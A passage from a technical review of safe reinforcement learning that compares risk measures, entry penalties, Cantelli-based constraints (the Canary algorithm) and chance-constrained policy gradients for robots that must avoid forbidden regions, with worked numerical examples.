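- **Positive homogeneity.** $\rho(\beta Z) = \beta\rho(Z)$ for $\beta \ge 0$. Doubling all the costs doubles the deposit, and a change of currency makes no difference.
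- **Subadditivity.** $\rho(Z + Z') \le \rho(Z) + \rho(Z')$. Two robots together need no more than the sum of their separate deposits, since one may do well when the other fails.

Majumdar and Pavone add two more axioms. Combining costs that always rise and fall together should bring no diversification benefit, and costs with the same distribution should have the same risk. The mean, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six.

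Their example against mean-variance compares two controllers under four equally likely disturbances. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first controller's cost is lower under one disturbance and the same under the other three. But here too, variance counts an unusually low cost as risk. The first controller's mean plus variance is $2.5 + 1.25 = 3.75$, against $2.75 + 0.6875 = 3.4375$ for the second, so a robot that minimizes this sum picks the second controller, even though its average cost is higher.

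Mean-variance is translation invariant, because adding $c$ to every cost raises the mean by $c$ and leaves the variance unchanged. Majumdar and Pavone are therefore slightly too harsh when they say it satisfies only the last of the six properties. The variance by itself is not translation invariant, and this is what matters for a forbidden region. Luo and colleagues point out that dispersion measures are location invariant, $D(X - c) = D(X)$, and that no function can be both location invariant and translation invariant. For the entry indicator, translation invariance gives $\rho(1) = \rho(0) + 1$, so the measure is higher by 1 when entry is certain than when the agent never enters, whereas location invariance gives $D(1) = D(0)$, so the measure is the same in both cases.

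Majumdar and Pavone also want risk assessments to be consistent over time. If one plan is less risky than another in every situation that can arise at the next step, it should be less risky now. Entry probability passes this test because its value now is the average of its possible values one step later. The spread of entries fails it. Suppose a robot tosses a coin at the start to choose between routes A and B. After the toss, the spread is zero on either route, but on route D it stays at 0.09 until the robot reaches the edge of the zone. Before the toss, the coin plan's spread is 0.25, so it looks riskier than D.

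Majumdar and Pavone doubt that subadditivity means much for a humanoid whose cost adds up errors in its posture and its gaze, since the robot cannot do one task without the other. They also consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but object to them for costs that vary in size. Take one plan that costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and another that costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. If the plans are compared only by the smallest cost that each exceeds with probability at most 0.3, the second plan ranks as better, with 1.99 against 2. If every entry into a region is equally forbidden, the objection doesn't apply, because $I$ can never be more than 1.

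### Limiting the weight on spread

A defender of dispersion measures can answer that the objective also includes the mean, and that with a suitable $\lambda$ the combination may satisfy the axioms. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (Han, Wang and Wu, 2023) shows that for a loss $X$ and a dispersion measure $D$ that scales with $X$, such as the Gini deviation, $\mathbb{E}[X] + \lambda D[X]$ is monotone exactly when $\lambda D[X]$ never exceeds the gap between the largest possible loss and the mean.

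For example, the entry indicator has a largest value of 1 and a mean of $p$, so the gap between them is $1 - p$. The Gini deviation divided by this gap is $p$, which is at most 1, so $\lambda \le 1$ is enough, as it is for returns. For the standard deviation, the ratio is $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which grows without bound as $p$ approaches 1, so every positive $\lambda$ fails. Every positive $\lambda$ also fails for variance, because a penalty of $k$ per entry makes the ratio $kp$, which can exceed any limit if $k$ is large enough. With $k = 5$, variance ranks entry probabilities correctly only if $\lambda \le 0.2$, well below the $\lambda$ of 2/3 that deterred the robot from route D.

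With the Gini deviation and $\lambda \le 1$, the designer can safely cap

$$p + \lambda\, p(1-p).$$

For $0 \le \lambda \le 1$, the slope of $p + \lambda p(1-p)$ is $1 + \lambda(1 - 2p)$, which is at least $1 - \lambda$. The expression therefore increases with $p$ and is highest for a policy that enters the region in every episode. Capping it is equivalent to capping $p$, which is a chance constraint. At $\lambda = 1$, for example, the expression equals $1 - (1-p)^2$, the probability that at least one of two independent episodes enters the region. Capping it at 0.0199 admits exactly the policies with $p \le 0.01$.

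If $\lambda$ is above 1, the score no longer always ranks policies by how often they enter the region. At $\lambda = 3$, a policy that enters in a third of episodes scores 1, the same as a policy that always enters, and any policy with an entry rate between those two scores worse than both. The variance of a safety cost can still be useful when the cost takes many values, since Cantelli's inequality turns a mean and a variance into a bound on the probability of exceeding a budget. The entry indicator doesn't need such a bound because its mean is already the probability of entry.

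*Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (2025) describes a repair from finance for mean-variance criteria on the return. The investor may set aside any non-negative part of the outcome before computing the mean-variance score, and the criterion uses the best score achievable this way. In the example with two controllers, setting aside the better controller's advantage of 1 makes it match the other, so it no longer ranks lower. *Variance-Averse n-Step Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Long-Horizon Environments* (2026) uses a criterion that weights the return at quantile level $u$ by $(\delta+1)(1-u)^\delta$, where $\delta \ge 0$ sets the level of caution and is not a probability limit. When $\delta + 1$ is a whole number, this criterion is the average of the worst return among $\delta + 1$ independent episodes. At $\delta = 1$ it equals the mean minus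 the Gini deviation. The paper proves that for every $\delta$ the criterion never prefers a uniformly worse distribution of returns.

That guarantee favors route B, which goes through the forbidden zone. With an entry penalty of 1, B returns 9 in every episode and A returns 8, so every monotone criterion must rank B at least as high as A. Fixing the flaw in mean-variance makes the robot more rational about its return, but the route through the zone still has the higher return.

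On route D, a monotone criterion can do better than the Gini deviation if it puts enough weight on bad outcomes. With $k = 5$, the Gini deviation of D is 0.45, so for $\lambda \le 1$ its score stays at 9.05 or above and D wins. If the criterion is instead the expected worst return among five episodes, D scores 7.95 and A wins with 8. With $\lambda = 1$, the Gini deviation even raises the entry penalty needed to keep the robot out of the zone from 10 to about 10.5, because the spread term also lowers the score of C.

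### When a large entry penalty is enough

If a penalty keeps the agent out by lowering its mean return, the designer may need only a large penalty and no spread term. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves that any penalty at or above some finite size makes every optimal policy both safe and as good as the best policy that obeys the hard constraint. The proof assumes that the robot starts in the viability kernel, that its dynamics are deterministic, and that once entry into the forbidden region is unavoidable, it happens within some fixed time $T$.

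The last condition matters because of discounting. In one of their examples, a robot drives on a shelf and earns −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end. If it drives off the near edge, it earns +1 per unit of time while it falls and pays the penalty when it hits the ground. Rewards at time $t$ count with weight $e^{-t/\tau}$. For a shelf of length $L$ and a speed of $v$, the penalty must exceed

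$$\tau\left(2 - e^{-L/(v\tau)}\right)e^{T/\tau} - \tau.$$

With $\tau = 1$, $L = 1$ and $v = 0.2$, this is about 4.4 for a fall of 1 unit of time, 39 for 3 units and 295 for 5. The longer the fall, the less the penalty counts when the robot decides to drive off the edge.

The size of the penalty needed depends on the reward too. Massiani and colleagues also study a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it is rewarded only for resting at its target orbit, any positive penalty works. If it gets the same reward for being near that orbit at any speed, it is rewarded in some states from which failure is already certain, and the penalty must be at least 111 times the reward.

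Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, have a simpler formula for a similar setting. An agent that enters the region stays there and receives $-C$ at every later step. If unavoidable entries happen within $H$ steps and rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, safe actions always have higher value than unsafe ones when

$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}.$$

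If the robot that needs a metre to stop from 2 metres per second can go no faster, it enters the region at most one second after entry becomes unavoidable, which is ten steps at ten decisions per second. With rewards between 0 and 1, $C$ must then exceed 0.11 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1.87 for $\gamma = 0.9$. These values are modest, but the proof again requires deterministic dynamics. For a learned model, it requires predictions that always include the true next state, and an agent that assumes the worst predicted state will occur. The algorithm that Thomas and colleagues tested averages over the predictions instead, because this worked better in practice.

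With noise, the penalty has to grow as the agent's influence on entry shrinks. The threshold of 10 on the factory floor is a ratio: the extra return of route D over C, divided by the entry probability of 0.1 that D adds. If D entered only once in a thousand episodes, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, generalise this ratio to tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state. Their penalty is

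$$(r_{\max} - r_{\min})\,\frac{D}{C}$$

where $D$ is now the largest expected number of steps to the end of the task and $C$ measures how much the choice of policy changes the probability of ending safely. With rewards between −1 and 0, a $D$ of 20 steps and a $C$ of 0.1, the penalty is 200. The definition of $C$ takes the smallest difference between any two policies, which is zero if two of them are equally safe, as routes A and C are. It makes sense only for policies that differ in safety. Even then, the theorem promises the lowest achievable entry probability, which is not zero if the noise can always carry the agent into the region.

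When the robot can choose among infinitely many entry probabilities, there may be no finite penalty that keeps it out of the zone. Suppose it can pass the zone as closely as it likes, and that accepting an entry probability $p$ raises its return by $10\sqrt{p}$. If the penalty for entry is $k$, the robot maximises $10\sqrt{p} - kp$ by choosing $p = 25/k^2$. A penalty of 100 gives $p = 0.0025$ and one of 1,000 gives $p = 0.000025$, but no finite penalty brings $p$ to zero.

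*Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that a penalty on the excess over a limit, $\kappa\max\{0, g - b\}$, gives exactly the constrained solution once $\kappa$ exceeds the problem's Lagrange multiplier. The theorem requires a concave objective, a convex constraint and at least one solution strictly inside the limit. A hard constraint has no such solution, because it sets the limit on entry probability at zero and a probability cannot be negative. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, typically need an infinite coefficient to give the exact solution. The square is almost flat near the limit, so it barely penalises a small violation.

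A fixed entry penalty works poorly when the designer allows some risk, for the same reason that the multiplier made the robot keep switching between routes C and D. In a small example by Massiani and colleagues, the best policy under the risk limit takes the forbidden action a tenth of the time, but no penalty makes that frequency better than every other.

These theorems also describe optimal policies, which training may not produce. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy. Many algorithms also give the agent a bonus for acting randomly, to keep it exploring. Such an agent gives every action some probability, including the ones that lead into the region. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends the result of Massiani and colleagues to this case, but there a large enough penalty guarantees only a relaxed requirement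 called δ-safety.

### What a single reward cannot rank

Training often ends with an imperfect policy, so it matters how the reward ranks policies below the best one. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask which rankings can be expressed by a single reward that depends only on the current state and action. They show that for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, some reward makes that policy optimal. Expressing a ranking of all policies is much harder. If one reward can express a ranking based on several signals, then a weighted sum of those signals expresses it. For return and entry, this means a score of the form $\mathbb{E}[R] - kp$.

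A chance constraint does not fit this form. With a limit of $\delta = 0.1$, route D is allowed and earns more than C, so it should rank above C, which requires $10 - 0.1k > 9$ and hence $k < 10$. A robot that mostly takes D and occasionally B can have an entry probability of 0.11 and a mean return of 10. That probability exceeds the limit, so this policy should rank below A, which requires $10 - 0.11k < 8$ and hence $k > 18$. No $k$ satisfies both. Skalse and Abate prove that the same conflict arises for every constraint of this kind, except in degenerate cases such as when all policies satisfy it. They also prove that a single reward cannot express the usual forms of risk aversion, in which the agent maximises a concave function of its return.

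The hard constraint has the same problem, even on the factory floor, where a penalty above 10 makes C the best route. Suppose a robot takes C in 99 per cent of episodes and D in the rest. Its mean return is 9.01 and its entry probability is 0.001. Under a strict prohibition it should rank below a robot that takes A, which never enters the zone, but this requires a penalty above 1,010. If the robot takes D only once in ten thousand episodes, the penalty has to exceed 100,000. A penalty of 20 is more than enough to make C the best route, but an algorithm that stops before finding the best route can still rank a robot that sometimes enters the zone above one that never does.

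## Using the mean and variance of a safety cost to bound violations

A limit on the variance of the entry indicator allows a robot to enter the region every time, because the variance is then zero. Variance is more useful for a safety cost that builds up during an episode, such as the energy a robot draws from its battery, if the mean is also limited. Tangri and Calliess combine the mean and variance in Canary, an algorithm designed to keep the probability of exceeding a cost budget below a chosen threshold.

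### From a mean and a variance to a probability

Let $C$ be the total safety cost of an episode, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\ell$ be the budget. The designer wants the chance constraint $\mathbb{P}(C > \ell) \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ plays the part that $\delta$ played on the factory floor. Cantelli's inequality limits how often $C$ can exceed its mean by $t$ or more, for any $t > 0$:

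$$\mathbb{P}(C - \mu \ge t) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2}.$$

This bound holds for every distribution with a finite variance. For any $u \ge 0$, if $C - \mu \ge t$, then $C - \mu + u \ge t + u$, and so $(C - \mu + u)^2 \ge (t+u)^2$. The mean of $(C - \mu + u)^2$ is $\sigma^2 + u^2$, so the probability that $C - \mu \ge t$ is at most $(\sigma^2 + u^2)/(t+u)^2$. This is smallest at $u = \sigma^2/t$, where it equals the bound above.

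If the mean is below the budget, the designer can set $t = \ell - \mu$ and require the bound to be at most $\varepsilon$. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,\sigma^2 \le (\ell - \mu)^2,$$

and taking square roots gives

$$\mu + \sqrt{\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}}\;\sigma \le \ell.$$

The mean cost has to stay below the budget by a fixed number of standard deviations, and that number is much larger than it would be for a Gaussian cost.

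| Threshold $\varepsilon$ | Cantelli multiplier | Gaussian multiplier | Violations the Gaussian multiplier can let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.00 | 1.28 | 38% |
| 0.05 | 4.36 | 1.64 | 27% |
| 0.02 | 7.00 | 2.05 | 19% |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 2.33 | 16% |

The last column gives Cantelli's bound for a policy that only just passes the Gaussian test. Tangri and Calliess remark that assuming a Gaussian tail underestimates the risk, and the column shows by how much in the worst case. A designer who tolerates violations in 5 per cent of episodes and uses the Gaussian multiplier of 1.64 may get them in as many as 27 per cent.

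### The worst distribution

Suppose a robot has a battery of 150 units, $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, and the energy used per episode has a standard deviation of 10. Cantelli's condition then limits the mean to 80 units. If energy use were Gaussian, a robot with that mean would run out about once in a trillion episodes, and a mean of 129 would be acceptable.

But another robot might use 78.6 units in 98 per cent of episodes and 150 in the remaining 2 per cent. Its mean and standard deviation are also 80 and 10. A designer who knows only those two numbers can't tell the robots apart, so a smaller multiplier would be unsafe for the second.

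The same expression is the highest possible CVaR for a given mean and variance. CVaR is the average cost in the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes. It equals the weighted average cost over all episodes when those in the worst fraction have weight $1/\varepsilon$ and the others have weight zero. The weights have mean 1 and variance $1/\varepsilon - 1$. The gap between CVaR and the mean is the covariance of the cost with the weights, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon}$. The battery with two possible outcomes reaches this limit.

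The result has a longer history in finance. El Ghaoui, Oks and Oustry (2003), in *Worst-Case Value-At-Risk and Robust Portfolio Optimization*, derived the formula for value at risk, the level that losses exceed with probability at most $\varepsilon$. Others later found the same formula for CVaR. Cai, Mao and Song (2026), in *Conditional value-at-risk under reward-penalty mechanism with applications to robust portfolio management*, show that the two worst cases can differ once a manager counts losses above some level more heavily. They also restate an older bound on the average overrun,

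$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C - \ell)] \le \tfrac12\Big(\mu - \ell + \sqrt{\sigma^2 + (\ell-\mu)^2}\Big).$$

For the battery, this is at most 0.36 units per episode, so the mean and variance bound the size of violations as well as their frequency.

*Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures* (Li, 2016) generalises the formula to any risk measure that averages outcomes with weights that increase as outcomes get worse. The worst case is $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{w - 1}$, where $w$ is the average squared weight. For the mean plus the Gini deviation of a cost, the weight at quantile level $\alpha$ is $2\alpha$, so $w = 4/3$ and the worst case is $\mu + \sigma/\sqrt3$. The Gini deviation is therefore at most $\sigma/\sqrt3$, which is the inequality that the maze papers misprinted.

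The Gini deviation can also bound violations directly, because the probability of exceeding the mean by $t$ is at most the Gini deviation divided by $t$. But with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a Gaussian cost, the designer would need a margin of 11.3 standard deviations instead of 4.36.

### Three nested tests

A policy that passes Cantelli's condition has a CVaR of at most $\ell$, because even the largest CVaR possible with its mean and variance is within the budget. It also satisfies the chance constraint, because if more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of episodes exceeded the budget, all of the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ would exceed it, and so would their average. Each test is therefore a safe approximation of the next, meaning a stricter condition that guarantees the one the designer wants. *Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses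 CVaR for this reason in a controller that plans ahead with a model, but each limit applies to a single time step, not a whole episode.

The entry indicator shows how much each step costs. Let the budget be 0.5, so that any entry is a violation, and let $\varepsilon = 0.05$. The chance constraint allows $p \le 0.05$. The CVaR of the indicator is $p/0.05$ for small $p$, so the CVaR test allows $p \le 0.025$. Cantelli's condition in its squared form is

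$$19\,p(1-p) \le (0.5 - p)^2,$$

which holds when $p$ is at most 0.0127. A policy has to enter about four times less often than the designer is willing to tolerate.

The squared condition also holds when $p$ is at least 0.9873. A robot that enters every time satisfies it, because the left side is then 0 and the right side is 0.25. Only the limit on the mean, $p \le 0.5$, rules out such a robot.

With a budget of zero, the mean limit becomes $p \le 0$, which is the hard constraint. A variance limit adds no further restriction, because an indicator that is never 1 has zero variance.

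Moving the budget towards 1 makes the test less conservative. At 0.99 it allows $p \le 0.049$, almost the full 0.05, even though the forbidden event is the same. At exactly 1 the test fails, because a robot that enters the forbidden region in every episode always has a cost of 1 and never exceeds the budget.

Counting steps in the region instead of entries makes the test much stricter. If each entry lasts 30 steps and the budget is 0.5, Cantelli's condition allows about one entry in 68,000 episodes. A direct limit on $p$ avoids all of this unnecessary strictness, so Canary is justified only for costs that carry information before a violation happens.

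### How Canary updates a policy

Canary first adds a number to the state: the safety cost so far in the episode, $y_t$. A robot with a nearly empty battery should behave differently from one with a full battery, even in the same position. The extra number also makes the variance easier to learn. Without discounting, the square of the total cost splits into a sum over steps:

$$C^2 = \sum_t \big(c_t^2 + 2\,y_t c_t\big).$$

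For example, costs of 2 and then 3 contribute 4 and $9 + 12 = 21$, which add up to $5^2 = 25$. The agent can therefore learn the mean of $C^2$ the same way it learns the mean of any other accumulated cost.

The constraint also contains $\mu^2$, a product of two averages that cannot be written as a sum of per-step costs. Products of this kind also caused trouble for variance penalties on the return. Canary predicts the mean after an update and squares the prediction. The estimate of the constraint from a batch of $N$ episodes is too low by $\sigma^2/(\varepsilon N)$ on average, so the policy looks slightly safer than it is. At $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $N = 100$, the error is $0.5\sigma^2$, about one per cent of the constraint's variance term, $49\sigma^2$.

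Each update follows constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an earlier method that maximises the predicted return within a trust region. The trust region is the set of policies whose action probabilities stay close to the current ones, because the predictions are reliable only nearby. Canary measures the distance by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and limits it to 0.01. Within that region it chooses among three kinds of update:

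1. If some nearby policy is predicted to satisfy both Cantelli's condition and the mean limit, Canary maximises return subject to both.
2. If nearby policies can meet only the mean limit, it ignores the reward and reduces the violation of Cantelli's condition while keeping to the mean limit.
3. If even the mean limit is out of reach, it reduces the mean cost as far as the trust region allows.

The order matters because Cantelli's condition contains a square. When the mean cost is already above the budget, raising it further makes $(\ell-\mu)^2$ larger, so an algorithm that enforced only the squared condition could make an unsafe policy worse.

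### What the theory guarantees during training

Tangri and Calliess bound how far a single update of the first kind can miss. Let $\Delta$ be the size of the trust region and $\gamma_c$ the discount factor for the safety cost. Let $a$ be the largest average change in predicted cost, over all states, from following the new policy's action instead of the old policy's, and let $\tilde a$ be the same quantity for the squared cost. With

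$$K = \frac{\sqrt{2\Delta}\;\gamma_c}{(1-\gamma_c)^2},$$

the new mean is at most $\ell + Ka$, and the excess in the squared condition, $\tfrac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\sigma^2 - (\ell-\mu)^2$, is at most

$$K\left[\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\,\tilde a + 2\ell a + \frac{2a}{\varepsilon}\left(\mu_{\text{old}} + \frac{a}{1-\gamma_c}\right)\right].$$

These bounds limit the size of a violation but don't rule one out, and they can be very loose. With $\Delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma_c = 0.99$, $K$ is 1,400, so a change of 0.01 in $a$ allows the mean to overshoot by 14. The proof also assumes that the predictions are exact and that the update satisfies the predicted constraints, but the algorithm estimates these predictions from samples and simplifies them to linear functions of the network's parameters. The experiments don't discount the safety cost ($\gamma_c = 1$), so the formula divides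 by zero and gives no finite bound for them.

A second result uses Cantelli's inequality in the opposite direction. If the mean is more than $\sigma/\sqrt{1/\varepsilon - 1}$ above the budget, the policy must break the chance constraint. For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, a policy is safe if its mean is at least $7\sigma$ below the budget and unsafe if its mean is more than $\sigma/7$ above it. Between those values, the mean and variance do not determine whether the policy is safe. An update of the first or second kind cannot move the policy into the certainly unsafe range if the new policy's standard deviation is at least $7Ka$.

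### Learning when violations are rare

A strict chance constraint leaves few violations to learn from. To measure the effect, Tangri and Calliess compare methods by relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. At a relative variance of 1, the estimate's standard deviation is as large as the true value.

For each method, the relative variance is roughly one over the number of episodes that contribute to the estimate. Take a batch of 100 episodes, a threshold of 0.02, a violation probability of 0.01 and a cost that is positive in every episode:

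| What the algorithm estimates | Episodes that contribute | Expected number |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability | those over the budget | 1 |
| CVaR | the worst fraction $\varepsilon$ | 2 |
| Mean and variance | those with any cost | 100 |

In the first row, the gradient has a relative variance of at least 0.99, and 37 per cent of batches contain no violation. CVaR is only a little better. If the cost has an upper limit, the CVaR can be easy to estimate at small thresholds, but its gradient is not. Estimates of the mean and variance use every episode, no matter how small the threshold is.

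This advantage depends on the cost being dense, meaning that most episodes incur some of it. If the cost only indicates whether the agent entered the forbidden region, Canary learns from the same few episodes with entries as a method that limits the entry probability directly.

A designer might try to fix this by also penalizing closeness to the region. Suppose an ordinary episode costs 1, an entry adds 100, and the robot enters once in a thousand episodes. The cost is now dense, but almost all of its variance still comes from the entries. About nine in ten batches of 100 episodes contain no entries, so their estimated variance is zero, although the true variance is about 10. With a budget of 100 and a threshold of one in ten thousand, such a batch passes the test even though the robot enters ten times as often as the threshold allows.

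The stability result rules out this case by assumption. It requires that rare, very large costs do not dominate the averages, that the contributions of the mean and the squared cost do not nearly cancel, and that the policy is not at the edge of the constraint. Energy use plausibly satisfies the first condition, because a robot usually drains its battery a little at a time. Collisions may not, because one wheel slip can take the robot from a safe position into the forbidden region.

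An extra margin can cover some estimation error. The controller with single-step CVaR limits accounts for every distribution whose mean and covariance are close to the estimates. For a single cost, if the true pair $(\mu, \sigma)$ lies within a distance $r$ of the estimate, Cantelli's condition needs an additional margin of $r/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which is about $7r$ at $\varepsilon = 0.02$. But the designer still has to know $r$, and a batch with no entries into the forbidden region provides little information about it.

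### A frozen lake and a battery

In the first version of their paper, Tangri and Calliess tested an earlier form of the algorithm on two tasks with five random seeds each. One task, IcyLake, is a four-by-four grid of tiles with a reward of 1 at the goal. A tile of deep snow always has a cost of 2. An ice tile has a cost of 0.5, plus another 10 if the agent slips, which happens one time in ten. Ice therefore has a lower average cost, 1.5, but is riskier. The safety constraint allowed the total cost to exceed 15 in at most 5 per cent of episodes.

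Plain PPO and CPO, which limits the average cost, both took the shortest path across the ice. A route of six ice tiles has an average cost of 9, but there is an 11 per cent chance of two or more slips, which put the total above 15. CPPO, a version of PPO with a penalty on CVaR, met the constraint on average but still had violations. Only the method based on Cantelli's inequality switched entirely to the snow, where six tiles have a cost of exactly 12. As in most of the tests with noisy squares, the safe choice sacrificed little reward, because the agent gets the same reward at the goal whichever tiles it crosses.

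In EcoAnt, a harder task, a simulated four-legged robot with noisy motors has to run as fast as it can on a limited battery, and the episode ends if the battery runs out. The tolerated probability of running out was 10 per cent. With a battery of 500 units, which was ample for an untrained robot, the robot trained with the Cantelli method never ran out during training. CPO, which received a cost only when the battery was empty, and CPPO both had failures. With 50 units, the untrained robot violated the constraint from the start. The Cantelli method brought energy use under control while the robot still ran competitively, but CPO and CPPO struggled to earn any reward within the limit.

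The best evidence for using the mean and variance is that the robot never failed with the large battery. It could learn that it was using too much energy before it ever ran out. A robot that gets a signal only when it enters a restricted zone gets no warning beforehand.

The later version of the paper, which introduced the name Canary, lowered the threshold to 0.02 and ran 30 seeds. It added PointGoal, a navigation task, and a version of CPO with a CVaR constraint. Tangri and Calliess searched over settings only for CPPO, so its poor results are not due to a lack of tuning. On IcyLake, all twelve settings in the search exceeded the budget in 32 to 37 per cent of episodes while collecting nearly the full reward. On EcoAnt, stronger penalties reduced violations up to a point, but the violation rate never fell below about twice the threshold, and still stronger penalties destroyed the reward.

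Canary's own weakness at this threshold is that it requires average use to stay seven standard deviations below the budget. EcoAnt now had a budget of 150 units, as in the battery example. If the standard deviation were 10, the robot could use at most 80 units on average, 38 per cent less than under a Gaussian assumption, and a robot that has to run fast would be slower as a result. Canary's updates also don't take reward into account when no nearby policy satisfies the condition.

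On EcoAnt and PointGoal, every seed ended with Cantelli's condition unmet, so Cantelli's inequality certifies none of the policies. They may still satisfy the chance constraint, since the condition is much stricter than it needs to be for most distributions. Evidence about their violation rates has to come from counting violations in test episodes. This is practical at a threshold of 0.02, because 149 independent episodes without a violation are enough to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below the threshold.

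## Limiting the probability of entry: a drone and a humanoid robot

Canary learns from a cost that builds up before a violation. If a robot near a restricted zone has no such cost to learn from, the designer has to limit the entry probability $p$ itself. Mestres and colleagues developed a training method for such limits and tried it on a humanoid robot and a small drone. In the experiments, however, they replaced the limit on $p$ with a stricter limit on the number of unsafe steps.

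### Entry probability as an average

Since $p$ is the mean of the entry indicator $I$ over whole episodes, the chance constraint $p \le \delta$ is a limit on an average:

$$\mathbb{E}[I - \delta] \le 0.$$

Its gradient is the usual policy gradient with $I$ in place of $R$:

$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}\Big[(I - b)\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Training against this probability long predates the work on the drone and the humanoid. Geibel and Wysotzki maximised $\xi\,\mathbb{E}[R] - p$, starting from $\xi = 0$, which gives the safest policy the algorithm can find. They then raised $\xi$ step by step until the entry probability $p$ passed the limit.

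One of their tests also shows why they did not use variance. A tank feeds a distillation column for 16 time steps. The outflow should stay near 0.8, and the tank level must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. The reward is minus the squared deviation of the outflow from 0.8, so a policy that always chooses 0.8 gets the best possible return, zero, in every run, and its return has zero variance. But with the random inflows in the experiment, this policy leaves the level above the upper limit after four steps in about 30 per cent of runs. An earlier risk-averse algorithm, which reacts to the variability of the return, chose this policy at every risk setting.

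With a limit of 0.1 on the probability of leaving the allowed range, the learned controller had a total squared deviation of 0.020, compared with 0.048 for an earlier analytical method. However, the learned controller had an advantage because it could react to the current tank level, while the analytical method fixed all its outflows in advance. When the learned controller also had to fix its outflows in advance, its deviation was 0.062.

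Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, put the chance constraint into a policy gradient method. Their algorithm adds $\lambda$ times an indicator to each episode's cost, where the indicator equals 1 if the total safety cost reaches a budget. It adjusts $\lambda$ as PPO-Lagrangian does. If the safety cost counts unsafe steps and the budget is 1, the constraint limits $p$. They proved that the method converges to a locally optimal policy, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit. The hard constraint can't meet that condition, and the theorem doesn't cover violations before convergence.

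Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, say that their earlier work gave the first explicit gradient for the probability of staying safe. But the update by Chow and colleagues already contained this gradient for finite sets of states and actions.

### An update that respects the limit

Mestres and colleagues want the limit to hold during training as well as at the end. Let $J$ be the mean return and $\theta$ the policy's parameters. The ordinary update moves $\theta$ along $\nabla J$. Their method, robust safe gradient flow, instead moves along the direction $\xi$ that is closest to $\nabla J$ among those satisfying

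$$\alpha\,(p - \delta) + \nabla p^\top \xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert \xi \rVert^2 \le 0,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants. The new parameters are $\theta + h\xi$ for a step size $h$.

The allowed steps form a ball centred at $-\nabla p/\beta$, which points in the direction that reduces the entry probability $p$ fastest. If $p$ is below the limit $\delta$, the ball contains the zero step and some steps that raise $p$ a little. If $p = \delta$, the zero step lies on the surface of the ball, and every other allowed step lowers $p$. If $p$ is above $\delta$, the policy has to take a step that lowers $p$.

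The quadratic term is there because a gradient is only a local prediction. Suppose that the gradient of $p$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then a step changes $p$ by at most $h\nabla p^\top\xi + \tfrac{L}{2}h^2\lVert\xi\rVert^2$. Substituting the condition on $\xi$ gives

$$p_{\text{new}} - \delta \le (1 - \alpha h)(p - \delta) - \frac{h}{2}(\beta - Lh)\lVert\xi\rVert^2.$$

If $h$ is smaller than both $\beta/L$ and $1/\alpha$, the last term can only help satisfy the limit, and the factor $1 - \alpha h$ is positive. A policy that starts within the limit then stays within it. If a policy starts outside, each update multiplies its excess by at most $1 - \alpha h$. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, corrects violations only after they occur.

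All of this assumes exact values of $p$ and its gradient, while the algorithm has only estimates. Let $e_p$ and $e_\nabla$ be the largest errors in the two. The guarantee then becomes

$$p_k - \delta \le \Pi_k\,(p_0 - \delta) + (1 - \Pi_k)\left(e_p + \frac{e_\nabla^2}{2\alpha(\beta - Lh)}\right),$$

where $p_k$ is the entry probability after $k$ updates, $h$ is the largest step size and $\Pi_k$ is the product of the factors $1 - \alpha h$ so far. A designer who knows the last bracket can subtract it from $\delta$ in advance and keep the original limit.

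The guarantee holds with high probability over a fixed number of updates. It requires bounded estimates, enough fresh episodes before every update, and at least one allowed direction at each update. According to the formula, keeping the sampling error in $p$ below 0.01 throughout 1,000 updates with 95 per cent confidence takes about 226,000 episodes per update. Estimating the gradient also takes more episodes as the number of parameters grows, and the network for one of the humanoid tasks has more than 160,000 parameters.

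### Counting unsafe steps instead of entries

In their experiments, Mestres and colleagues found that the entry indicator tended to stall learning, possibly because it is so sparse. The update rule suggests how this can happen. The indicator $I$ has the same value whether the agent spends 3 steps in the region or 300, and an untrained humanoid may violate its limits in every episode of a batch. If the baseline $b$ is the batch average, $I - b$ is then zero everywhere, and so is the estimated gradient. No direction satisfies the condition, and the method falls back on a step of $-\nabla p/\beta$, which is also zero.

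Counting steps separates those two policies. The number of unsafe steps, $N$, is never smaller than $I$. For an episode that runs from step 0 to step $T$, taking averages gives the union bound:

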